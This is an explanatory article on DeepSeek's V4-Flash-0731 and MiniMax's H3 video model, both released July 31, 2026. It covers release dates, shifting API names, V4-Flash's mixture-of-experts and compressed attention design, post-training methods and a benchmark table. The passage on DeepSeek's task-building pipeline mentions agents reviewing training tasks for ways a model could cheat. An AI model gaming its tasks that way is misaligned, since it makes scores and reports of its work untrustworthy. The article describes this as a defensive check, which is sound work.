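# The DeepSeek and MiniMax releases of July 31, 2026: V4-Flash and H3

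## What DeepSeek and MiniMax released on July 31, 2026

DeepSeek and MiniMax are Chinese companies that develop artificial intelligence models. On Friday, July 31, 2026, DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Flash, a language model that answers questions, writes code and operates software. It was a retrained version of a model that DeepSeek's customers had been using since April. On the same day, MiniMax launched H3, a new model that generates short videos with sound.

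DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous outside China in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. MiniMax is a Shanghai company founded in 2022, one of the well-funded startups known as China's "AI tigers". In January 2026 it became the second of them to list its shares, after Z.AI, according to The Standard's *MiniMax releases new video generation model H3 shares rise 16 percent*.

Many readers learned of the two announcements as a single story. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, covered them alongside ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.5, which was announced the same day. Liu called V4-Flash DeepSeek's "flagship", but it is the smaller of the two V4 models. The larger one, V4-Pro, did not change that day. Other reports got H3's launch date wrong. Reading the companies' own dated records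 closely is enough to correct most of these errors.

### Models, weights and APIs

A model in this sense is a very large mathematical function that a company has fitted to data. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the finished numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without going through its maker. Some companies let anyone download their weights, under a licence the company chooses, which is usually called "open weights". Others keep the weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests over the internet to the model on the company's servers and get answers back. DeepSeek and MiniMax do both.

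Parameter counts give a rough idea of a model's size. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion, according to daily.dev's *DeepSeek V4 Preview Release*, a summary of DeepSeek's April announcement. Each model uses only a small fraction of its parameters at each step, 49 billion for V4-Pro and 13 billion for V4-Flash, so these smaller numbers better indicate how much computation a step takes. H3 has 33 billion parameters.

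Those steps operate on tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and can be small patches of the picture or slices of sound in a video model. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Both V4 models have a context window of one million tokens, enough for several novels or a large codebase.

On July 31 DeepSeek reported that V4-Flash scored far higher on agent benchmarks than V4-Pro Preview, its own larger model from April. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and using the results to choose its next step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

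DeepSeek uses "preview" and "official" to label two stages of the same product. In April it released preview versions of both V4 models, which developers could already use and download. The official versions came later and replaced them. However, DeepSeek described the official V4-Flash API as being in "public beta", meaning it was open to everyone but still being tested.

### What changed at DeepSeek, and what did not

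The main record is DeepSeek's *Change Log*, a page in its developer documentation that lists new models and API features by date. Two sentences in the short July 31 entry are enough to answer most questions about the release.

V4-Flash-0731, the official version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, has the same architecture and size as V4-Flash Preview and "was only re-post-trained". Post-training follows the initial training on a large body of text and shapes how a model reasons, answers and uses tools.

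The other is a note on scope: "This update only upgrades the DeepSeek-V4-Flash API." DeepSeek added that the V4-Pro API and the models in its app and on its website were unchanged, and that the official V4-Pro would follow soon. The Chinese edition of the log, *更新日志*, has the same note, so the restriction is not a translation error. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026), one of the shortest outside reports, kept closest to the note.

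According to the scope note, the DeepSeek app was not running V4-Flash-0731 on August 1, so users' impressions of the app that week don't reflect the new model. The next change to the app and website in the log is the arrival of the official V4-Pro on August 13.

The new version, V4-Flash-0731, also accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's Responses API, and DeepSeek adapted it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers who already used Codex could now run it with V4-Flash as the underlying model.

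DeepSeek also published the model's weights, which the log entry doesn't mention because it covers only the API. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, linked to them the same day on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The download was 167 gigabytes. Willison gave the model's size as 304 billion parameters, 20 billion more than the usual figure for V4-Flash. DeepSeek says the size did not change, so the two counts most likely include different things.

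DeepSeek released V4-Flash a little late and without V4-Pro. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) noted that the company had been aiming for mid-July and that many had been waiting for V4-Pro.

### One name, several models

On July 31, DeepSeek kept "deepseek-v4-flash" as the name programs use to request V4-Flash through its API. A program using this name reached V4-Flash Preview on July 30 and V4-Flash-0731 on August 1, with no change to its code. DeepSeek presented this as a convenience, and for most customers it was one. But if a program began to behave differently that weekend because of the new model, its developer could not have found the cause by searching the code.

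The model behind the API name "deepseek-v4-flash" changed again on September 10, when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, retired V4-Flash from its API and redirected requests for the old name to the new model. This was a much bigger change than July's, since V4.1 Flash belongs to a new family with a different architecture and accepts images. The name had now pointed to three models in less than five months. DeepSeek describes the redirect as a temporary measure for compatibility and asks developers to use "deepseek-flash" instead. That name always points to the latest Flash model, so the model behind it will change too.

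Other companies run DeepSeek's models on their own servers, where the same name could refer to a different model. Tencent Cloud told its customers that it was postponing the automatic upgrade until it had fully tested the new version, and that "deepseek-v4-flash" would keep pointing to the Preview. For a time, identical requests to DeepSeek and Tencent therefore reached different models. Microsoft avoided the problem by putting the date in the name of its catalogue entry, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026), version 2026-07-31.

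So readers need the host and the date, as well as the name, to identify the model behind an answer, a bill or a test score. For example, Liu's article cites a ranking of the most-used models in July on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, with "DeepSeek V4 Flash" in second place. According to Tencent Cloud's notice, the official version became available at 18:00 Beijing time on July 31, so practically all of that use was of the Preview. The ranking is evidence that developers liked V4-Flash before the upgrade, but it doesn't show how they received the upgrade.

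A copy of the V4-Flash-0731 weights downloaded in August will still be the same model in December, which is one reason researchers who want to repeat an experiment prefer open weights to an API.

### When H3 came out, and in what form

MiniMax released H3 on Friday, July 31, 2026, according to *Models*, the release list in its developer documentation. Baptista, reporting for Reuters from Beijing that day, also wrote that MiniMax had released the model on Friday. Some other reports give July 30 or August 3, and MiniMax's announcement page is undated.

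The July 30 date is probably due to time zones, since it is still July 30 in California until 3 p.m. on July 31 in Beijing. August 3 is when MiniMax published H3's weights, with a second announcement. The launch announcement had said only that MiniMax planned to publish them "in the coming days", subject to applicable laws and regulations. MiniMax's *New Releases* page for investors lists the two announcements as separate posts, the later one headed "MiniMax H3 Is Now Open Source".

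Open Source For You's *MiniMax Releases H3 Multimodal AI Model To Challenge Seedance 2.5* (2026) confused the two events, dating the official release to August 3 but saying the weights would follow within a few days. It apparently combined the date of the second announcement with the text of the first. Willison (2026), in *PipeNetwork/minimax-h3-mlx*, wrote on August 4 that H3 had come out "two days ago", which would be August 2. Willison lives in California, so the time difference could also explain that date. Willison was already running a version of the model on a laptop by then, so the weights were certainly public.

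On July 31, MiniMax launched H3 as a service on its own servers. Customers supply a written description, with optional reference images, video clips and audio recordings, and H3 returns a video of up to 15 seconds with stereo sound, at up to 2K resolution (roughly 2,000 pixels across). It can also edit existing footage or transfer a movement from one video to another. MiniMax gives an example prompt for a clip that combines the camera movement of one video, the character from a picture and the vocals from an audio file. The company's earlier video models were called Hailuo, and it dropped the architecture of Hailuo 02 for H3.

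The August 3 download left out two parts of this service, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. One is the module that produces the 2K resolution. The other, H3-Context-IR, translates the user's prompt and reference material into a structured form that the video model can use. "H3" can therefore mean either the complete system on MiniMax's servers or the part that anyone can run at home, and an evaluation of one may not apply to the other. Unlike MiniMax, DeepSeek released its weights and API service on the same day.

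### Timeline, April to December 2026

Most of DeepSeek's dates below come from its two change logs, and most of MiniMax's come from its release list. The December entries for both companies come from press reports. Dates that depend on the time zone are given in Beijing time.

| Date (2026) | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | DeepSeek | V4-Pro Preview and V4-Flash Preview |
| July 24 | DeepSeek | Planned retirement of the old API names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" |
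| July 31 | DeepSeek | V4-Flash-0731: API in public beta, weights published |
| July 31 | MiniMax | H3 launched as a service |
| August 3 | MiniMax | H3 weights published, without two components |
| August 13 | DeepSeek | V4-Pro-0813 in the app, on the website and in the API |
| August 17 | DeepSeek | New API prices |
| August 21 | DeepSeek | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, an experimental model that can take in images |
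| September 10 | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash; V4-Flash retired from DeepSeek's API |
| October 17 | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash updated; search API opened to developers |
| October 19 | MiniMax | M3.1 Flash, an open-weight language model |
| November 10 | MiniMax | H3 Image, an open-weight image model built on H3 |
| November 13 | DeepSeek | Web search, file reading and other app functions added to the API |
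| December 3 | DeepSeek | Policy on systemic risks published, then withdrawn |
| December 4 | MiniMax | M4, a new flagship model, reported |

The two names that DeepSeek planned to retire on July 24, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", had belonged to older DeepSeek models. From April 24 they led to V4-Flash, "deepseek-chat" to its quick mode and "deepseek-reasoner" to the mode that generates reasoning before answering. Some customers were therefore using V4-Flash Preview without having asked for it by name. DeepSeek announced the July date three months ahead, but its log has no later entry confirming that it removed the names on schedule.

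On August 13, when DeepSeek released V4-Pro, it also introduced three levels of reasoning effort (low, high and max) for both V4-Pro and V4-Flash, which let customers choose how long a model reasons. The new prices took effect at midnight Beijing time at the start of August 17. The English log lists this as 16:00 UTC on August 16, which is why some accounts are off by a day.

DeepSeek offered V4-Flash-0731 on its own servers for 41 days. Users must now run the downloaded weights or find another host that still offers it. DeepSeek had apparently planned to end API service for V4-Pro on September 14, but on September 10 it announced that it would continue the service in response to demand. H3 has had no successor, and in December MiniMax still listed it as its current video model.

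DeepSeek commissioned an independent risk assessment of V4-Pro-0813 from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, which published it on November 25, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. On December 3 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks, which restated its commitment to open weights and set out for the first time the conditions under which it would not release them. The document was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day, as 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported, and the text now circulates in copies that readers saved.

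MiniMax's M4 takes text and images and has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active for each token. Its context window is one million tokens, the same as V4-Flash's. MiniMax calls it the most intelligent model it has trained. The company released H3's weights three days after launch. Before it releases M4's weights, it wants to complete internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

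## How DeepSeek-V4-Flash works and how it was retrained

DeepSeek changed V4-Flash's weights on July 31 but kept its design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the April previews, is therefore still the best account of how V4-Flash-0731 works. NVIDIA lists the same main components in its description of its own compressed version of the July model. The April report also explains how DeepSeek trained the Preview, but DeepSeek has published very little about how it retrained the Preview to produce V4-Flash-0731.

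V4-Flash is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and passes that list through 43 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability of coming next to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most of DeepSeek's design work went into reducing the computing resources that the attention and feed-forward parts need.

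### A mixture of experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through the whole feed-forward part of each layer. V4-Flash uses a mixture of experts instead, with 257 smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer. Each token goes through seven of them. One is a shared expert that processes every token. A small routing network chooses the other six from the remaining 256 by computing how well each matches the token's current list of numbers.

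The layer sizes in *DeepSeek-V4* account for the model's total and active parameter counts. Each expert has about 25 million parameters, so the 257 experts in each of 43 layers hold about 278 billion, nearly all of the model's 284 billion. Each token uses seven experts per layer, which come to 7.6 billion parameters across all layers. The attention parts and everything else that every token passes through bring the number in use to roughly 13 billion.

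This saves computation but not memory. The model may use any of the experts for the next token, so a computer running V4-Flash has to keep all of them in memory. DeepSeek reduces the memory needed by storing most expert weights as 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Rounding numbers this coarsely can damage a model, so DeepSeek simulated the rounding during post-training to let the model adapt to it. The 4-bit storage is the main reason the July download was only 167 gigabytes.

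The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because DeepSeek didn't assign experts to subjects such as chemistry or French. The model selects experts separately for every token in every layer. In the first three layers, a fixed rule selects them according to which token it is. In the other layers, a learned router selects them, and DeepSeek has to keep it from sending most tokens to a few experts, which would overload some hardware and leave the rest idle. It does this mainly by raising the selection scores of underused experts and lowering those of overused ones.

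The July download also contains an optional module that speeds up generation by drafting several tokens ahead. This module accounts for the extra 20 billion parameters in Willison's count, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Why long texts are expensive

To compute attention in each layer, the model first computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then uses those weights to average the earlier tokens' values. If the new token is "it", for example, its query may match the key of the noun that "it" refers to, and that noun's value will then make up much of the average.

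The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache (KV cache) instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token, and with ordinary attention the model has to read all of it to produce the next token. At a million tokens, that would mean reading a million entries in each of 43 layers for every new token. Agents run into this problem quickly because the files they open and the output of the commands they run stay in the context.

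V4-Flash merges tokens before storing them, using two methods that DeepSeek calls Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) and Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA). The first two layers use neither method and attend only to the 128 most recent tokens. The other 41 layers alternate between CSA and HCA. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), an outside study that ran experiments on V4-Flash, reports 21 CSA layers and 20 HCA layers.

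### Compressed Sparse Attention, step by step

CSA first merges every four tokens into one entry. The merged entry is a weighted average, and the model learns in training how to set the weights. For each token *j*, the layer computes a list of contents cⱼ and a list of scores zⱼ, each 512 numbers long. It adds a learned correction bⱼ that depends on the token's position in the block. A function called softmax then turns the corrected scores into positive weights sⱼ that add up to 1 across the tokens to be merged. The entry is:

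C = Σⱼ sⱼ ⊙ cⱼ, where s = softmax(z + b)

The symbol ⊙ means that the model multiplies the two lists number by number. Each of the 512 positions therefore has its own set of weights, so one entry can take some of its numbers mainly from the first token and others mainly from the third. For example, if four tokens contain 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one position, with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the merged number is 3.2. A plain average would be 5, but the first token's larger weight brings the result closer to 2.

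In CSA, the sum runs over eight tokens: the block's own four and the four before them. Each token therefore appears in two sums, with separate contents and scores for each. This makes neighbouring entries overlap, presumably so that a phrase straddling two blocks isn't split. Each entry still covers only four new tokens, so the cache has a quarter as many entries as the text has tokens.

Next, a small component called the lightning indexer decides which entries are worth reading. It has a shorter key of 128 numbers for each entry, made by the same kind of merging. The current token produces 64 index queries, and the indexer computes a score for each entry *e*:

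score(e) = Σₕ wₕ · ReLU(qₕ · kₑ)

Here qₕ · kₑ measures how well one index query matches the entry's key, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The weights wₕ, which depend on the current token, determine how much each of the 64 queries counts. These calculations use 4-bit numbers, so they take little compute. The layer keeps the 512 entries with the highest scores and performs ordinary attention only on those. Each entry serves as both key and value, which saves more space.

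In a text of a million tokens, CSA stores 250,000 entries, and attention reads 512 of them, which cover about 2,000 tokens, or 0.2% of the text. The indexer chooses again for every new token and in every CSA layer, so the model can draw on far more of the text over the course of an answer. The indexer is the weak point, because if it scores a relevant entry too low, the layer's attention leaves that entry out at that step.

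### Heavily Compressed Attention and the sliding window

HCA merges 128 tokens into each entry, using the same weighted average but without the overlap. This reduces a million tokens to about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them, so HCA needs no indexer. An HCA layer has access to the whole text, but only in coarse detail, because each entry represents roughly a paragraph.

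Both schemes can leave out the most recent tokens. A token can attend only to finished blocks that precede it, because an entry that covered later tokens would reveal the words the model is supposed to predict. Under HCA, up to 127 tokens just before the current one may belong to an unfinished block, and these are usually the ones that matter most. DeepSeek therefore adds a sliding window, so that every layer also attends to the 128 most recent tokens in uncompressed form.

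The table shows what each scheme does when V4-Flash generates one more token at the end of a text of a million tokens.

| | CSA | HCA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 21 | 20 |
| Tokens per new entry | 4 | 128 |
| Entries stored per layer | 250,000 | about 7,800 |
| Entries the indexer scores | 250,000 | none |
| Entries attention reads | 512 | about 7,800 |
| Recent tokens read uncompressed | 128 | 128 |

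CSA reads fewer entries than HCA but stores 32 times as many, and it takes up nearly all of the memory. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) reports that, for 32 simultaneous requests of about 64,000 tokens each, the CSA layers needed 14.1 gigabytes, a fifth of it for the indexer's keys. The HCA layers needed about a third of a gigabyte, and the sliding windows needed even less.

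### How much the compression saves

DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that, with a full context of a million tokens, V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation per token and 7% of the cache of V3.2, its previous main model. The larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation and 10% of the cache. V3.2 was already efficient, and DeepSeek estimates that the V4 cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a more conventional design, which stores eight sets of keys and values as 16-bit numbers.

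Some of V4-Flash's saving in computation comes from its smaller size rather than the new attention. It uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for V3.2, so it would need less computation even with V3.2's attention. V4-Pro is a better test of the new attention because it uses more parameters per token than V3.2 and still needs about a quarter of the computation. The percentages apply only to a full context. In a short conversation there is little to compress, so V4-Flash's advantage over V3.2 comes mostly from its smaller size.

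V4-Flash's cache is small, at around 3.5 kilobytes per token, or 3.5 gigabytes for a million tokens, not counting the sliding windows. This estimate is based on DeepSeek's report on the successor model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives that model's main cache as 890 bytes per token, roughly a quarter of V4-Flash's.

DeepSeek also keeps compressed entries on disk. When a request begins with text that the server has already processed, such as the same set of files, the server can read the stored entries and skip most of the work. The sliding windows are harder to store because they need an uncompressed entry for every token in every layer, which would take up about eight times as much space as the compressed entries. DeepSeek can save them all, save them at intervals, or save none and recompute the last 5,504 tokens (128 for each of 43 layers). The best choice depends on whether disk space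 or computing time is scarcer.

Compression reduces accuracy, though it is hard to say how much of the loss on long inputs it causes. On MRCR, a test of finding particular passages in a long conversation, DeepSeek found that the V4 models' scores held steady up to about 128,000 tokens and then declined. At a million tokens, V4-Flash Preview scored 78.7 with maximum reasoning and 37.5 with none. The model is therefore likely to miss things when the context window is full, especially with reasoning switched off.

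DeepSeek called the architecture relatively complex and said it had kept many components that worked in early tests to limit risk. It promised to simplify later models, and did so within five months. V4.1 Flash has no HCA layers, and its version of CSA drops the overlap between blocks. In the new report, DeepSeek also says that CSA's indexer has to score every entry in the text, which becomes a serious bottleneck when the text is very long. In V4.1 Flash, one layer in the second half of the network scans the full text, and later indexers in that half search only a shortlist.

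### Hyper-connections, Muon and the first round of training

Two other changes mainly help with training. In most transformers, each layer adds its output to a single list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. V4-Flash has four such lists and mixes them between layers, a technique called hyper-connections. In deep networks, repeated mixing can make the numbers grow out of control. DeepSeek therefore allows only non-negative numbers in each mixing table and makes every row and column add up to 1, so that mixing cannot amplify the signal. The other change is Muon, the method that adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. Muon rescales each adjustment so that no single direction dominates, and DeepSeek reports that the model learns faster and more steadily with it than with the older method.

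DeepSeek then trained V4-Flash to predict the next token on 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other text. It began with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million, introducing CSA's selection of entries at a length of 64,000. The model's error sometimes jumped during training, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the weights and capping the extreme values both worked as remedies, but DeepSeek wrote that it did not yet properly understand why.

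### Training the specialists

A model that has only learned to predict text is not yet much use as an assistant. For V4, DeepSeek's post-training had two stages. It first trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or following instructions. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. (DeepSeek calls the specialists "experts" too, but they are complete models and have nothing to do with the experts inside each layer.)

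Each specialist began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers from its domain. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce what scored well. DeepSeek uses its own reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same task.

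Suppose the model writes eight programs for one coding task and two pass the tests. A pass earns 1 point and a failure 0, so the group's average is 0.25. Training makes the tokens in the two passing programs more likely, because they scored 0.75 above the average, and the tokens in the six failing programs less likely, because they scored 0.25 below it. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every program's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. GRPO therefore needs a supply of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model at its current level, which matters for the July retraining.

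Tests can score a program but not an essay or a piece of advice, so many companies train a separate model on human judgements to score such answers. In V4's post-training, DeepSeek had the model being trained also grade its own answers against written criteria, and used reinforcement learning to improve its grading at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says that the method needed only a small set of human annotations. However, a model that grades its own answers may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, so the quality of the written criteria matters a great deal.

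### Merging the specialists by on-policy distillation

DeepSeek combined the specialists through on-policy distillation. The model being trained (the student) writes its own answer to a training prompt. At every token, DeepSeek compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of a specialist (the teacher), then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The coding specialist is the teacher for programs, and the mathematics specialist is the teacher for proofs. V4 had more than ten teachers, all DeepSeek's own models, so this differs from distilling a rival's model.

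"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own answers. If it trained only on its teachers' answers, it would see good reasoning from start to finish and get no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In V3.2, DeepSeek combined the domains with a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. It replaced that stage entirely for V4 because, it says, mixed reinforcement learning often makes the combined model worse than the specialists, as does averaging the weights of several models.

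The quantity that training tries to minimise is:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(S ‖ Tᵢ)

S stands for the student's probabilities, Tᵢ for those of teacher *i*, and wᵢ for the importance DeepSeek gives that teacher. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At a single point in the answer, it is a sum over every token *v* in the vocabulary:

KL(S ‖ T) = Σᵥ S(v) · log(S(v) / T(v))

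The result is zero if the student and teacher agree exactly, and positive otherwise. This version is called the reverse divergence because it weights each token by the student's probability, not the teacher's. It penalizes the student heavily for often writing something the teacher would almost never write, and much less for leaving out one of several good continuations the teacher might have chosen. That trade-off is sensible for a model that has to settle on one answer.

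Calculating the sum over the full vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so earlier work usually estimated it from only the token that the student happened to write. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The true divergence is 0.51. The estimate is −0.59 if the student wrote A and 1.61 if it wrote B. These estimates average out to 0.51 over many samples, but each is far off, and the first has the wrong sign. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it compares the complete sets of probabilities.

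With more than ten teachers and a vocabulary of about 128,000, storing all those probabilities would take an impractical amount of space. DeepSeek stores only the much shorter list of numbers that each teacher's last layer outputs, and recomputes the probabilities from it as needed during training. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so a processor has to hold only one teacher's final component in memory at a time. The system can use a practically unlimited number of teachers, and each can be much larger than the student.

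### How V4-Flash learned different levels of reasoning

V4-Flash can write out its reasoning before it answers. The Preview had one mode without reasoning and two with it, called High and Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for these modes, with different length limits and different penalties for long reasoning. With a weaker penalty, a model has more room to check its work instead of learning to stop as soon as it has a plausible answer. DeepSeek then used on-policy distillation to combine all the modes in one set of weights. In Max mode, the software also starts the prompt with an instruction to break the problem down completely and test the logic against unusual cases.

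How much reasoning helps depends heavily on the task. In DeepSeek's own tests of V4-Flash Preview, reasoning at the High level raised the score on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition from 40.8 to 91.9, and Max raised it to 94.8. On SWE Verified, a set of software bugs to repair, the corresponding scores were 73.7, 78.6 and 79.0. An agent repairing a bug can run the program and see what happens, which may be why it gains less from reasoning at length beforehand.

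DeepSeek's model card for V4-Flash-0731 on Hugging Face lists three reasoning levels: low, high and max. DeepSeek has not explained how it trained the low level. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the method used for the successor. DeepSeek put reasoning effort on a scale from 1 to 100 and reduced the penalty for each reasoning token exponentially as effort increased. It compared answers only with others at the same effort, so it did not judge brief answers against long ones. Low, high and max are 50, 75 and 100 on this scale. DeepSeek may have trained V4-Flash-0731 in a similar way, but this is a guess.

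In an ordinary conversation, V4-Flash drops its earlier reasoning from the context when the user sends a new message, because that reasoning is rarely useful again and takes up space. When tools are in use, it keeps all of its reasoning for the entire conversation. V3.2 kept reasoning while it was calling tools but discarded it at the user's next message, so an agent halfway through a long repair would have to work out again what it had ruled out and why. V4-Flash has room to keep this reasoning because it has a context window of a million tokens and a small cache.

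This only works if the harness uses DeepSeek's tool format. Some harnesses pass a command's output back as a user message, which may erase the model's reasoning at every step. *DeepSeek-V4* gives Terminus as an example and recommends turning reasoning off in such harnesses. If V4-Flash seems forgetful as an agent, the harness's format is the first thing to check.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about the July retraining

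In its change log, DeepSeek reported only new post-training on an unchanged network. In the model card, it also described the reasoning levels and the module for faster generation, and included a table of scores. It cited the April report for technical background, which predates the retrained model's release.

This leaves out nearly everything that another laboratory would need to repeat the work. DeepSeek did not explain how the new round of training differed from the old one, what data it used or what the model's knowledge cutoff is, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* noted. NVIDIA's documentation for V4-Flash-0731 lists the methods of collecting and labelling the training data as "Undisclosed". The phrase "re-post-trained" is ambiguous, since DeepSeek may have restarted post-training from the pre-trained model or continued from the Preview. The number of teachers, the amount of reinforcement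 learning and any changes to the algorithms are also unknown. Because both versions are available for download, researchers can measure how much the weights changed in each layer, but they can't recover the training tasks that caused the changes.

The short statement establishes that V4-Flash-0731 does the same amount of computation per token as the Preview, so its improvement did not come from a bigger model. Apart from any effect of how DeepSeek ran the tests, the whole improvement must come from better use of the same network.

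### Where the improvement may have come from

The cause can only be inferred, but the most likely explanation is that DeepSeek trained the model on many more and better agent tasks. The reported gains fit this. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, the score rose from 7.3 to 54.4, according to the model card. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions answered without tools, V4-Flash Preview scored 88.1 in April, and DeepSeek's September report gives 89.9 for the later version. GPQA leaves little room for improvement, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast, but a general increase in intelligence would probably have had broader effects.

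The September report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, is also the best evidence about DeepSeek's methods that summer. It describes the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation as in V4, with no new algorithms. DeepSeek writes that improvements in its artificial tasks and practice environments "account for essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training. V4.1 Flash came out less than six weeks after V4-Flash-0731. DeepSeek can hardly have built the whole system for producing those tasks in that time, so it probably used an earlier version for the July retraining.

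In rough outline, DeepSeek builds coding tasks from public GitHub projects and from difficult sessions in which its employees and partners used coding agents. One AI agent checks whether a project can run and be tested automatically, then designs a task with precise criteria for success. A second agent builds an isolated copy of the project and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several other agents attempt the task, and another reviews their attempts for errors, criteria that don't match the instructions and ways to cheat. If it finds a fault, a repair agent fixes the task and the review starts again. The repair agent also adjusts criteria that are too easy or too hard, which makes the tasks useful for GRPO training.

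Other factors may also have contributed. DeepSeek may have run reinforcement learning for longer, since its September report shows scores on coding tasks rising as training continues. V4-Flash may also have had stronger teachers. V4 learned from more than ten teacher models, and V4.1 Flash from more than 40, some with a different architecture from its own. The official V4-Pro came out 13 days after V4-Flash-0731, so DeepSeek may already have had improved versions of its larger model when it retrained the smaller one. If some of them served as teachers, part of V4-Flash's new ability came from a model with more than five times as many parameters.

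Alternatively, the model may have become especially good at working in DeepSeek's own harness, which the company used to test it on coding tasks. DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash in several harnesses, including its own and Anthropic's Claude Code, and reported that the model's coding ability carried over well between them. The company has not published a similar comparison for V4-Flash-0731.

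## Checking DeepSeek's benchmark scores

DeepSeek published V4-Flash-0731 with a table of scores on nine benchmarks, and the new model beat both April previews on all nine. DeepSeek chose the tests and the rivals, and it ran its own model. Most AI companies do the same, and the numbers can still be accurate, but a reader should check them before relying on them. These steps work for most releases:

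1. Find out what a model has to do in each test and what counts as a success.
2. Read the notes on the set-up, especially the harness, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts.
3. Check whether the other models in the table had the same set-up.
4. Look for results from people who ran the test themselves with different software.
5. Work out how far chance alone could move the score.
6. Compare the model with the ones available now, which may not be the ones in the table.

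### The table in the model card

Copies of the model card on Hugging Face and in NVIDIA's documentation have identical figures. DeepSeek compared V4-Flash-0731 with the two previews, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Benchmark | V4-Flash Preview | V4-Flash-0731 | V4-Pro Preview | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 61.8 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
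| NL2Repo | 39.4 | 54.2 | 38.5 | 69.7 | 48.9 |
| CyberGym | 38.7 | 76.7 | 52.7 | 83.1 | none given |
| DeepSWE | 7.3 | 54.4 | 12.8 | 58.0 | 46.2 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 49.7 | 70.3 | 55.9 | 76.2 | 59.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 15.8 | 25.2 | 16.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 |
| AutomationBench Public | 10.8 | 25.1 | 12.8 | 27.2 | 12.9 |
| DSBench-FullStack (internal) | 37.0 | 68.7 | 41.8 | 71.6 | 61.8 |
| DSBench-Hard (internal) | 25.8 | 59.6 | 31.1 | 71.7 | 54.5 |

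V4-Flash-0731 scores higher than GLM-5.2 on every benchmark where both have a score, and lower than Opus 4.8 on every benchmark in the table, by half a point to more than 15 points. DeepSeek described it as "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available", but Opus 4.8 was no longer the strongest. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and Opus 5 by the end of July, and the table includes neither.

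All nine tests measure how well the model works as an agent, mostly in programming. The table includes no tests of factual knowledge, mathematics or reading long documents, where the retraining may have helped much less. The scores in the last two rows come from DeepSeek's own unpublished test sets, so nobody outside the company can reproduce them.

### What the models had to do

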